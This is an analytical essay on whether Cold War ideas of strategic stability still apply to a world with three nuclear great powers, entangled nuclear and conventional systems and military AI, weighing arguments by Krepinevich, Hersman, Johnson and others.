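# Does Cold War strategic stability still hold with several nuclear powers and military AI? The critics' case

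## Strategic stability between two nuclear superpowers

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building large nuclear arsenals, and it shaped their arms-control talks for decades. Since 2018 three writers have objected to different parts of the idea, arguing that it poorly suits a world with several nuclear rivals, mixed nuclear and conventional forces, and military artificial intelligence.

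Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst, argued in *The Eroding Balance of Terror* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2018) that deterring aggression had become harder. In a 2022 essay, also carried by the Hudson Institute, he argued that China's build-up was replacing a two-power nuclear system with a less stable three-power one. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2020) argued that a crisis may no longer escalate in steps and can jump straight from low-level conflict to strategic confrontation. Its author, Rebecca Hersman, then directed a nuclear programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *AI and the Bomb* (2023), James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, worries that AI leaves leaders less time to decide and gives outsiders new ways to set off a nuclear crisis.

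None of these critics gives up on deterrence. Krepinevich's longer report, the Hudson Institute's *The Decline of Deterrence*, concludes that deterrence strategies still work and need more effort. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes Johnson's book as building its case from Cold War concepts, including deterrence and strategic stability.

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first when war seems near. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to enlarge or improve an arsenal in peacetime. However, Michael Gerson, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), found no universally accepted definition of strategic stability and no agreed way to measure it. Christopher Ford, who wrote another chapter, later joked in *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability*, on the New Paradigms Forum, that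 the book probably had as many definitions as authors. According to *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), Washington and Moscow did not agree on a text that used the term until June 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over.

### Why a secure second strike matters

Thomas Schelling, the economist usually associated with the idea, recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the word "stability" came from elementary physics. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance instead of collapsing. For nuclear forces, stability depends on what would be left after a surprise attack. A state has a secure second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive such an attack to inflict devastating retaliation.

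*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959) argued that a country's ability to deter an attack depends on how many of its weapons would survive one, rather than how many it has beforehand. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated that even a well-sheltered bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale.

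The table uses invented numbers to show how survival changes the incentives when two states face each other in a crisis. It gives the loss to one of them.

| What happens | Both forces secure | Both forces vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | 0 | 0 |
| This state strikes first | 100 | 40 |
| The rival strikes first | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*. Waiting then has an expected loss of 100*p*. If both forces are secure, striking first brings a loss of 100, because the rival's surviving weapons destroy the attacker, so waiting is better for any *p* below 1. If both forces are vulnerable, a first strike destroys most of the weapons the rival would have used to retaliate, and the loss from striking first falls to 40. Attacking is then better than waiting if *p* is above 0.4.

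Nobody in the example wants a war, but if each leader merely suspects that the other has made the same calculation, *p* rises on both sides. Schelling called this "the fear of being a poor second for not going first", and he compared the superpowers to two gunfighters in a duel that the quicker draw wins.

By the same logic, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, testified in the 1960s that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union build forces that could survive an American attack, which puzzled some senators. As Schelling retells it, McNamara reasoned that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought their own weapons were vulnerable. Vulnerability also contributes to the arms race, since a state that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first hour has to build more of them or hide them better.

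### Assured destruction, parity and the ladder

In 1964 McNamara judged that 400 surviving weapons would be enough for deterrence because they could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Strategists called the ability to destroy an attacker's society after absorbing its first strike "assured destruction", and "mutual assured destruction" when both sides had it.

The 400 must be left after an attack, so the peacetime arsenal has to be a good deal larger. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The first is to operate safely and affordably in peacetime. In war, the force must survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy sheltered targets. If a weapon had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets.

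Parity means rough equality in the size of arsenals. Both governments pursued it from 1969, when they opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and Krepinevich describes parity and mutual assured destruction as the two supports of the old system. A state with 400 safe weapons does not strictly need to match its rival, but parity still mattered. Washington had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons and did not want them to think it was the weaker side. A rival's extra warheads also become dangerous if it can use them for counterforce, which means aiming at an enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems instead of its cities.

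Accurate missiles with several independently aimed warheads made it possible to destroy most of an enemy's missiles in a first strike. If two warheads are enough to destroy a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles of the same type, which carry fifty warheads. Krepinevich describes three choices for the victim, all of them bad. It can fire its few surviving weapons at an alert and mostly intact enemy force, with little hope of success. It can destroy the attacker's cities and lose its own. Or it can hold its surviving weapons back to protect its cities, while the attacker uses its surplus weapons to make demands. Both superpowers answered by keeping some forces ready to launch on warning, before enemy warheads could arrive.

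The threat of assured destruction was meant to deter all-out war. The best-known guide to conflict short of that was Herman Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder, which set out 44 steps from crisis to all-out nuclear war. The recognised barriers between levels of conflict are called firebreaks, and the most important is the one between conventional and nuclear war. The ladder helps only if both sides recognise the same steps and respond in proportion, and Hersman doubts that either condition holds.

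In a memo in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan any nuclear use as bargaining, with a few detonations to raise the shared risk until Moscow backed down. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that three weapons would bring six in reply, then twelve, until one side decided that a full first strike made more sense. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats the memo as evidence of an unresolved conflict in his work, because he recommended both stable deterrence and the deliberate manipulation of nuclear risk at almost the same time.

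The ladder also doesn't show how nuclear stability affects conflicts on its lower rungs. In 1965 Glenn Snyder proposed the stability–instability paradox, the idea that stability at the nuclear level makes smaller conflicts more likely because neither side expects them to end in nuclear war. The superpowers fought through proxies and kept some informal rules, such as leaving each other's central territory alone. It is less clear whether other states will accept that arrangement. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, notes that India has suffered two decades of attacks by Pakistani-sponsored militants and may be considering counterforce as a way out.

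### What the critics say has changed

Six assumptions carry most of the weight in this picture:

- Each superpower had one main nuclear rival. Both built more than 20,000 weapons and could largely ignore states with a few hundred. Krepinevich starts from the loss of this condition.
- The two arsenals were similar in size, which he thinks three great powers cannot all achieve.
- Nuclear and conventional systems were separate enough for a firebreak to hold. This is a main target for Hersman, who points to shared sensors, command systems and missiles.
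- Leaders had time to decide. Krepinevich worries about nuclear neighbours with short warning times, Johnson about the speed of machines.
- Leaders weighed costs and risks in much the same way. Krepinevich's Hudson report disputes this with behavioural research: people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and in a crisis both sides may believe that they are the ones losing.
- The two governments controlled who could start a crisis. Hersman doubts it because of online proxies, and Johnson because of third parties with AI tools.

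### Did the Cold War meet these assumptions?

For long stretches, the Cold War did not fit the model of two evenly matched rivals. By Gerson's figures, the United States had 428 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 25 in 1951, and 1,169 to 120 two years later. Despite this lead, American officials spent those years worrying about a Soviet surprise attack. The assumption of a single rival held better, though China, then a minor nuclear power, became extremely anxious about nuclear use during its 1969 crisis with the Soviet Union.

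Leaders often had little time to decide. Krepinevich acknowledges that early-warning systems several times reported attacks that were not happening, and that American or Soviet forces came uncomfortably close to launching. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025) adds the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for a real strike. Launch on warning, which leaders adopted to protect the second strike, made such errors more dangerous because it left less time to find out whether an attack was real.

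American leaders also did not assume that their opponents reasoned as they did. In a 1975 estimate, US intelligence judged that Soviet leaders probably expected civil defence to preserve a political and economic cadre through a nuclear war. Washington had less control over its own war plans than it seemed to. A 1974 presidential directive called for options that would spare major Soviet cities, to give Moscow a reason to show restraint. Scott Sagan recounts, in the *Book Review Roundtable* that Mahnken introduced, that a general and a Pentagon official discovered in the 1980s how the military's target planners had defined "city". Under that definition, a strike meant to spare the cities would have destroyed all of them anyway, so a president who chose an intermediate option would have got something close to the largest one.

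The most sustained attack on the view that the Cold War nuclear balance was stable is Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979 based on declassified records. Green asks why, if mutual assured destruction was secure, the United States spent so heavily on counterforce after both sides had it. He argues that American leaders thought the balance was delicate and that they could gain an advantage by competing. Competition reassured allies and forced Moscow to spend money on protecting its weapons. Even the arms-control treaties helped the United States compete, because they capped the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, and left accuracy and submarine-hunting largely unrestricted.

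A former American intelligence official told him and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal, but this is one anonymous recollection. His firmer evidence is a State Department assessment from November 1976. It forecast that, once the United States had deployed its planned MX missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s would destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads, and called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike".

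The forecast is less conclusive than it sounds when compared with McNamara's benchmark, because a tenth of any force above 4,000 warheads is still more than 400. However, those surviving warheads would have had to get past the remaining obstacles with a damaged command system.

Charles Glaser, whose own work Green criticises, made a similar objection in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021). Soviet submarines were most exposed in years when Soviet land-based missiles were still highly survivable, and Moscow later modernised the submarines and put missiles on mobile launchers. On the American side, the best possible attack on either the bombers or the missiles would have warned the crews of the other. Glaser accepts that Soviet leaders had grounds to doubt their future ability to retaliate, and Green agrees that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War. They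 disagree mainly about whether creating such doubt was worth the money and the risk. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, calls Green's target a straw man.

Fiona Cunningham objects in the Talmadge roundtable that the United States may be the exception. China lived for decades with a small force built only for retaliation and showed little interest in matching other powers' arsenals, much as the theory of assured destruction would predict. Green concedes that he cannot explain China's Cold War behaviour. He thinks its present build-up fits his theory, but says the theory will have failed for China if Beijing stops well short of an assured-destruction capability.

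Of the two parts of the definition, crisis stability held, at least in the sense that no one launched, and second-strike forces are a plausible part of the reason. Arms-race stability mostly failed, even though the two rivals were of similar size and had negotiated limits. *Strategic stability in a new era* still considers the two-power structure stabilising, because Washington and Moscow learned from their crises and built treaties and communication links. That may be right, but a single rivalry that ended without nuclear war cannot show how much of the outcome came from the structure and how much from luck. The Cold War also broke several of the six assumptions, so Krepinevich, Hersman and Johnson cannot make their case just by pointing out that today's world breaks them. They have to show that a third great arsenal, mixed forces or AI makes a first strike or an arms race more likely than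 it already was.

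## Arithmetic and formal models of three nuclear rivals

Krepinevich's first essay, in the January/February 2019 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, argued that deterrence was weakening for several reasons beyond the number of warheads. The United States now had two major rivals, and the smaller arsenals in Asia were growing. Russia had designed nuclear weapons with very low yields to use if it was losing a conventional war, and he thought the firebreak between conventional and nuclear war was slowly disappearing. Competition had also spread to satellites, computer networks and undersea cables, where attack is often easier than defence and the victim may not know who attacked.

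Some of these changes directly affect the first-strike calculation. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syrian air defences never fired at the aircraft, though none was stealthy, and some people suspect that a cyberattack had blinded them. A government that thinks it can blind a nuclear rival like this will expect to suffer less retaliation if it strikes first. Nuclear states close to each other also get less warning than Washington and Moscow did, so their leaders may authorise junior commanders to launch. In his longer report for the Hudson Institute, Krepinevich points out that even one commander who takes more risks than the leader would weaken deterrence.

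The rest of his case is psychological. People soon treat what they have gained as their own, but after a loss they keep comparing their position with what they used to have. In 1941 Japan counted its conquests in East Asia as Japanese and the United States did not, so each thought the other was taking something away. Krepinevich expects the same problem in the South China Sea. He adds that political leaders tend to be optimists who double down when things go badly. He still concludes that deterrence may be "the worst form of defense, except for all the others". These psychological tendencies are a good reason to doubt that deterrence is ever automatic, but a weaker reason to think that it has declined, because his examples include Pearl Harbor, Stalin's Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis.

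A third great nuclear arsenal would be new, and in 2022 he tried to work out what it would change.

### Why three states cannot all have parity

Krepinevich's 2022 essay starts with satellite images from 2021 that showed 120 new missile silos on the edge of the Gobi Desert and another 110 in Xinjiang. He then supposes that China builds up to 1,550 deployed weapons, the limit that the New START treaty set for the United States and Russia. American planners might want to match the Chinese and Russian forces combined, which would take 3,100 weapons. Russian planners would probably want the same.

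Suppose three rival states have arsenals of size *a*, *b* and *c*. If the first state matches the other two combined, *a* = *b* + *c*. If the second also matches the other two combined, *b* = *a* + *c*. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *b* = *b* + 2*c*, so *c* must be zero. Two states can therefore each match their combined rivals only if the third has no weapons.

Each of the three states can still try to match the other two combined. If all three start with 1,550 warheads and take turns, the first goes to 3,100, the second to 4,650 and the third to 7,750. The first then needs 12,400. Krepinevich calls this a Red Queen's arms race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

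The algebra is right, but it applies only to states that want to match their two rivals' combined arsenals. If three states have 1,550 weapons each, every one of them already has parity with each rival separately, and Krepinevich expects American modernisation to preserve at least that. Whether this is enough for a government depends on whether it expects its two rivals to fight on the same side, and on what it wants its weapons to do.

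### How many weapons have to survive

For assured destruction, a state needs only McNamara's 400 surviving weapons. Krepinevich assumes that an American force of 1,550 would still have 400 weapons after a Russian surprise attack. If China attacked instead, the United States could retaliate with those 400 but would then have too few left to counterbalance Russia. It would therefore need 800 survivors, which he says would "arguably" require an original force of 3,100. He thinks it close to fantasy that either rival would accept an American force of that size.

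The step from 800 to 3,100 follows only if the share of the force that survives stays at about 26 percent, or 400 of 1,550.

| Share that survives | Force needed for 400 survivors | Force needed for 800 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | about 1,550 | about 3,100 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 52% | about 770 | about 1,540 |
| 70% | about 570 | about 1,140 |

If 52 percent of warheads survive an attack, the 1,550 that New START allowed are enough for both rivals. The surviving share could also be lower than 26 percent, because Russia and China attacking together would have twice as many warheads to fire. Even 3,100 warheads might then not leave 800.

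Using a single percentage also ignores the difference between weapons in silos and weapons at sea. If the United States put 400 additional warheads on submarines that its rivals could not find, all 400 would survive, for a total of 1,950 surviving weapons. Krepinevich acknowledges that submarines might provide an assured-destruction force, since they are now very hard to detect, but he objects that they eventually have to return to port, where they are easy targets. This matters little for retaliation in the first days of a war, but more if Washington has fought China and wants to hold weapons back for months to deter Russia.

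He calls the exercise "merely illustrative" and notes that the three countries would not need the same number of surviving weapons. Russia would have to threaten two rivals with much larger populations, so it would need the largest force, and he doubts that Beijing or Washington would agree to that.

### Does a third rival make striking first more tempting?

Robert Oppenheimer compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. With three nuclear powers, an attacker would seem to have even more reason to hold back. If China attacked the United States, for example, it would use up weapons it needed to deter Russia.

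Krepinevich thinks this misdescribes the choice a frightened leader faces. Schelling's gunfighter believes he must shoot first or be shot. With three rivals, he also faces a second enemy waiting to take advantage of him if he is wounded. An American president who expected a Chinese attack would fear both the attack and being at Russia's mercy afterwards. Krepinevich argues that losing much of its arsenal would leave the United States more exposed to coercion, even if it kept enough weapons to destroy both rivals.

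Extending the invented numbers from the two-state crisis shows when he would be right. In that crisis, a state with vulnerable forces lost 40 if it struck first and 100 if it was struck, so a leader who thought an attack more than 40 percent likely would strike. A third state that exploits weakness would inflict a further loss *m* on the victim of a first strike, and a further loss *n* on a state that had struck first and spent its weapons. Striking is then better than waiting if the probability of being attacked, *p*, is above (40 + *n*) / (100 + *m*).

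If *m* is 50 and *n* is 10, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.33, and the third rival makes a first strike more tempting. If *m* is 50 and *n* is 30, the threshold rises to 0.47, and the third rival makes a first strike less tempting, as the scorpion argument says. In general, the threshold falls only if *n* is less than 0.4 times *m*, so a leader has to believe that striking first would leave the country much less exposed to the third power than being struck would.

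That depends a good deal on how many warheads each missile carries. By Krepinevich's figures, an attacker needs two to four warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. Destroying a hundred silos that hold single-warhead missiles would therefore use 200 to 400 warheads, more than the victim would lose. If each missile carried ten warheads, the same attack would destroy a thousand. He therefore recommends single-warhead missiles, which the United States plans for its next generation. China's missiles can carry up to ten warheads, and Russia was developing one that could carry fifteen.

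### The three-body problem

Krepinevich compares relations among the three powers to the three-body problem in astronomy. Given the positions and speeds of two bodies, an astronomer can calculate their future paths from a formula. For three bodies there is no convenient general formula, and a tiny difference in their starting positions or speeds can lead to very different paths. He acknowledges that the problem becomes manageable if one body has very little gravity compared with the others.

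The analogy suggests that studying the three powers two at a time may miss something important. It doesn't show that three powers are more likely to go to war, because a system can be hard to predict and still hold together, as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon have for billions of years. The analogy also leaves out governments' ability to talk to one another and change their plans.

US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, was using the phrase "three-body problem" before Krepinevich's essay came out. In July 2021 it asked outside researchers whether deterrence theory would change with two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength, and how to apply the three-body problem to them. A year later its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, made the comparison publicly in *2022 Deterrence Symposium Opening Remarks* (Richard, 2022). He said that a three-body problem does not break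 down into two simultaneous two-party problems, and that no three-body orbit stays stable without active correction. The second claim is too strong even as physics, since the Trojan asteroids have shared Jupiter's orbit for billions of years without active correction.

According to Breaking Defense's *The nuclear 3 body problem* (2022), Richard said in August that his command was "furiously" rewriting deterrence theory. He admitted he did not know what active stabilisation meant when the forces were political.

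### What the formal models say

The researchers had already answered no to the command's question. Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, argued that the number of rivals changes the structure of the problem but not the basic logic of deterrence. Her example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Russia might stay out, wait for an opportunity, start a separate conflict in Europe, or join China in the same war. American planners who always assumed that Russia would join China could provoke the escalation they wanted to prevent.

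Her report leans towards the scorpion argument that a third rival restrains an attacker. It models the three powers as players in a truel, a duel with three participants. Once leaders in a crisis seriously consider using nuclear weapons, each power can deter the others with a minimum force, and the winner is whoever stands by while the other two fight. On arms racing, the report is closer to Krepinevich. In theory, any two of the three could combine to deter the third, and a state that tried to escape this by outbuilding both would start "a devastating arms race".

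Frank Zagare, a game theorist at the University at Buffalo who contributed to that report, later built his own model. *Double deterrence* (Zagare, 2023), which its publisher, the research company NSI, also lists as *Tri-polar Deterrence*, separates three situations. If the two challengers act independently in separate disputes, existing theory applies to each. If they act as one, existing theory also applies, as it did in the Cold War. Only the third situation, in which one challenger moves and the other then decides whether to take advantage, needs new work.

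In his game, the first challenger either accepts the status quo or makes a demand. The defender then gives in or resists. If the defender resists, the first challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, the second challenger chooses whether to make its own demand. The second challenger can also make a demand if the defender gives in at the start.

Zagare allows for three types of first challenger. A determined one presses on whatever happens, a hesitant one backs down, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the second challenger to join. The second challenger's intentions therefore affect the first one's decision only if the first is cautious. They matter most when the defender's threat to resist is credible enough to deter a hesitant challenger but not a determined one. Zagare therefore advises the defender to concentrate on deterring whoever would move first.

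That advice is almost built into the game's rules, because the second challenger never gets a turn unless the first one acts. Zagare writes in a personal note that the conclusion surprised him but "in retrospect seems obvious". He also calls his results "highly contingent" on the order of moves and the players' preferences. The game contains no warhead counts and no surprise attack on nuclear forces, so it can't show whether 1,550 weapons are enough. It does weaken the claim that a third power makes existing theory useless. One result even supports Krepinevich, since Zagare puts the danger zone for a rising challenger just before or just after it reaches parity with the defender, although he means overall capability rather than warheads alone.

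### What the weapons are for

Krepinevich worries that a three-way race would draw in India, Pakistan and American allies such as Japan and South Korea. Hersman is also concerned about smaller nuclear powers. Krepinevich suggests that the three great powers might keep other countries out of the race by building much larger arsenals, perhaps 6,000 deployed weapons each, the level in the original START treaty.

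Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) argue in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* that the demand for more American weapons comes mainly from counterforce, the targeting of enemy nuclear forces. Acton (2025) explains in *Optimal Deterrence* that enemy nuclear weapons are the most numerous targets on the American list, so they largely determine how many warheads the United States needs. At two to four warheads per silo, the 230 silos that China was building in 2021 would add 460 to 920 warheads to the American requirement. A force meant only for assured destruction would not need to target those silos, though a larger Chinese arsenal could reduce the number of American weapons that survived a Chinese attack.

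James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the extra weapons would bring very little benefit. China and Russia can hide mobile missiles under bridges and in tunnels, or build more of them. Russia can also launch its missiles before American warheads arrive, and China will soon be able to. In a crisis, either country might use a few of its weapons for fear of losing them. Acton would take nuclear forces, their command systems and national leaders off the target list and aim at conventional forces and war-supporting industry instead. By his reckoning, the current American arsenal can cover those targets in both countries at once.

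Acton (2023) concedes in *Two Myths about Counterforce* that a large-scale attack of this kind would hit targets in cities, but so would a counterforce war. By one estimate he cites, strikes on China's three remote silo fields could kill millions of people even if they took shelter, mostly through fallout over Beijing.

Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, starts from a different list of tasks. In his chapter of Weaver and Woolf (2024), *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment*, he asks what the United States needs to deter China and Russia at the same time from both limited and all-out nuclear attacks. According to the Atlantic Council, which published the paper, he concludes that the United States may need more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Supporters of a larger force fear that one rival would attack while American forces were busy with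 the other.

They also dispute who started the arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2023) points out that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation. This is a fair objection to blaming that programme for China's build-up, but it doesn't rule out counterforce as a contributing cause, because the United States had already been targeting nuclear forces for decades.

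Weaver and Acton therefore disagree less about arithmetic than about whether it is worth trying to limit the damage from a nuclear war. Even a study group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that favoured counterforce accepted that such strikes would probably still leave a level of death and destruction that American leaders would find unacceptable, which supports Acton's view. But Acton's own proposal would calm a crisis only if Beijing and Moscow believed that Washington had really changed its targets, and he admits that at first they would not.

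### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. However, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

The three arsenals are far from equal. The Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 operational warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States had 3,748 warheads in 2023, including those in reserve. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Russia still has the largest arsenal and describes China as surging toward parity with the United States. If China kept adding about 100 warheads a year, it would reach 1,550 in 2033 or 2034, so Krepinevich's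 three equal forces remain a forecast.

His figure of 3,100 American weapons would take longer to reach. Acton estimated that the United States could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly quickly, for a total of roughly 2,550, by loading reserves onto existing missiles and restoring launchers it had converted under the treaty. He thinks further large increases would have to wait until at least the early 2040s because the replacement submarines and missiles are late.

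Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's end. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told Sputnik that the United States had said it was ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning those reserves (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman making the same complaint in September.

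China has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and until recently it kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Richard thought that the build-up was inconsistent with that policy and that the force was designed to coerce other nuclear powers. Acton allows for a more defensive motive, since building more weapons is the most reliable way to ensure that some survive. In November 2026 Xi Jinping met Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Blinova (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that all three agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

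A few days earlier, the American ambassador to NATO had said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The negotiators would face the parity problem. Acton argues that as long as the United States wants to be able to destroy both rivals' nuclear forces, it can't accept the same limit as each of them, and that neither China nor Russia can accept a lower limit than the United States.

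## Evidence from crises and attacks on nuclear-related systems

Hersman's *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* describes sudden, unintended jumps to a strategic crisis. She calls this wormhole escalation, after the shortcuts through space-time that some physicists have proposed. It is a form of inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a line that it thinks harmless but its opponent thinks significant. A forged video or a drone attack on a radar could start such a crisis even if the three great powers agreed on the same number of warheads.

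She describes three routes. Disinformation can paralyse leaders or panic them into acting. An attack on a warning or command system that serves both nuclear and conventional forces can look like the start of a nuclear war. Smaller nuclear powers can pull larger ones into their conflicts. She presents much of the argument as "what if" questions, so much of its strength depends on the cases.

### Disinformation

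A forged recording might persuade leaders to act before anyone exposes it. Leaders who know that a story is false may still give in to a public that believes it. A flood of contradictory claims can delay a decision, and a foreign government can turn part of a population against its own institutions during a crisis. None of this requires breaking into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Hersman thinks the secrecy around the American system may help a disinformation campaign, because the public knows too little about how it works to judge a false claim.

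From this she derives a "new nuclear paradox", a counterpart to Snyder's stability–instability paradox. As states compete to win without open fighting, the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between them falls.

Her examples are better evidence of confusion than of escalation. After the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory narratives on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in four weeks. Some EU states held back from criticising Moscow, but Western governments still expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, and the dispute did not come close to becoming a military crisis.

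The crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019 is a better case. After a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, WhatsApp users spread a claim that an opposition politician had offered the bomber's family a bribe. India then bombed what it said were terrorist bases at Balakot, in Pakistan. Pakistan sent aircraft over the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. India said he had first shot down a Pakistani F-16, but two American defence officials said the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing.

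Hersman thinks that false stories meant to influence an Indian election got out of control as India and Pakistan came close to a wider war. But the sequence of events doesn't show that the stories influenced either government's actions. India's air strike was a response to a real attack, and the dispute over whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16 began after the fighting. Hersman also acknowledges that the confusion allowed both governments to claim victory and stop. She calls this "borrowed time" and thinks the next crisis could escalate faster.

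### How an attack on a satellite could lead to a nuclear launch

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, sensors or command systems, so that an attack on one may hit or threaten the other. Hersman argues that early-warning systems used to be fairly safe in a conventional war, because destroying them would not have weakened the other side's conventional forces and would have looked unmistakably like the start of a nuclear attack. Armed forces now use some of the same sensors in conventional wars, which gives their enemies a reason to attack those sensors.

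Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe:

1. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect Russia's conventional ones, which helps missile defences in Europe to prepare.
2. Russia attacks the satellites so that its conventional missiles can get through.
3. The United States loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack on its own territory.
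4. American leaders have to guess the motive, and Russia might also blind the satellites before a nuclear strike.
5. If they guess wrong, they may put nuclear forces on alert, threaten to use them or, at worst, strike first. Russian leaders may then take the alert for preparation for an American first strike.

Acton calls the wrong guess "misinterpreted warning", but leaders who guess right can still feel pressure to act. A country that planned to launch on warning is more vulnerable once it has lost its sensors, and it may want to attack enemy nuclear forces while it still has the systems to do so.

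To see how much depends on step 4, suppose the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike in 50 out of 1,000 conventional wars like this one. These numbers are invented.

| | Satellites with only a nuclear role | Satellites with both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on them before a nuclear strike | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Attacks on them in a purely conventional war | about 10 of 950 | 475 of 950 |
| Chance that an attack on them means a nuclear strike is coming | about 82% | about 9% |

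Giving the satellites a conventional role raises the number of attacks on them from about 55 to 520, but makes each attack much weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. The worst case is a satellite that has both roles but whose owner still thinks of it as purely nuclear. That country's leaders would put the chance of a nuclear strike at 82 percent when the correct figure is 9 percent. In the earlier example of two states with vulnerable forces, striking first became the better choice once that chance exceeded 40 percent.

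China is now building a force with the same weakness. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a Pentagon assessment that China has large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so it can retaliate before they land. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) see a particular risk to satellites where nuclear and conventional warning systems overlap.

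### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has since attacked Russia's strategic early-warning network for what it described as conventional reasons. In late May 2024 its drones targeted two of the network's sites. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of two radars at Armavir, east of Crimea. At Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, the images showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar. The broadcaster RFE/RL puts the range of the Armavir radars at about 6,000 kilometres.

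A Ukrainian intelligence source said that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is plausible for Armavir. Acton calculated that the site could detect ballistic missiles over a narrow area that included Crimea, which Ukraine had begun attacking with American ATACMS missiles. Orsk was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

Acton (2024) warned in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that Moscow might expect more attacks of this kind, or suspect that Washington had ordered them to prepare for a nuclear war. Russian doctrine explicitly allowed nuclear use after a conventional attack on nuclear command systems, and the first Trump administration had made a similar threat about attacks on American systems. Acton thought a nuclear response unlikely, but he could imagine Russia raising its alert level to deter further attacks.

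Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated publicly that the United States might have known about the operations or even directed them. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, threatened an "asymmetrical response", and American officials told Kyiv they were concerned. The attacks did not lead to nuclear use or visibly escalate the war. However, this was an easier test than the satellite example. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could fear a nuclear strike only if it thought Washington was behind the drones. The rest of Russia's warning network also still worked.

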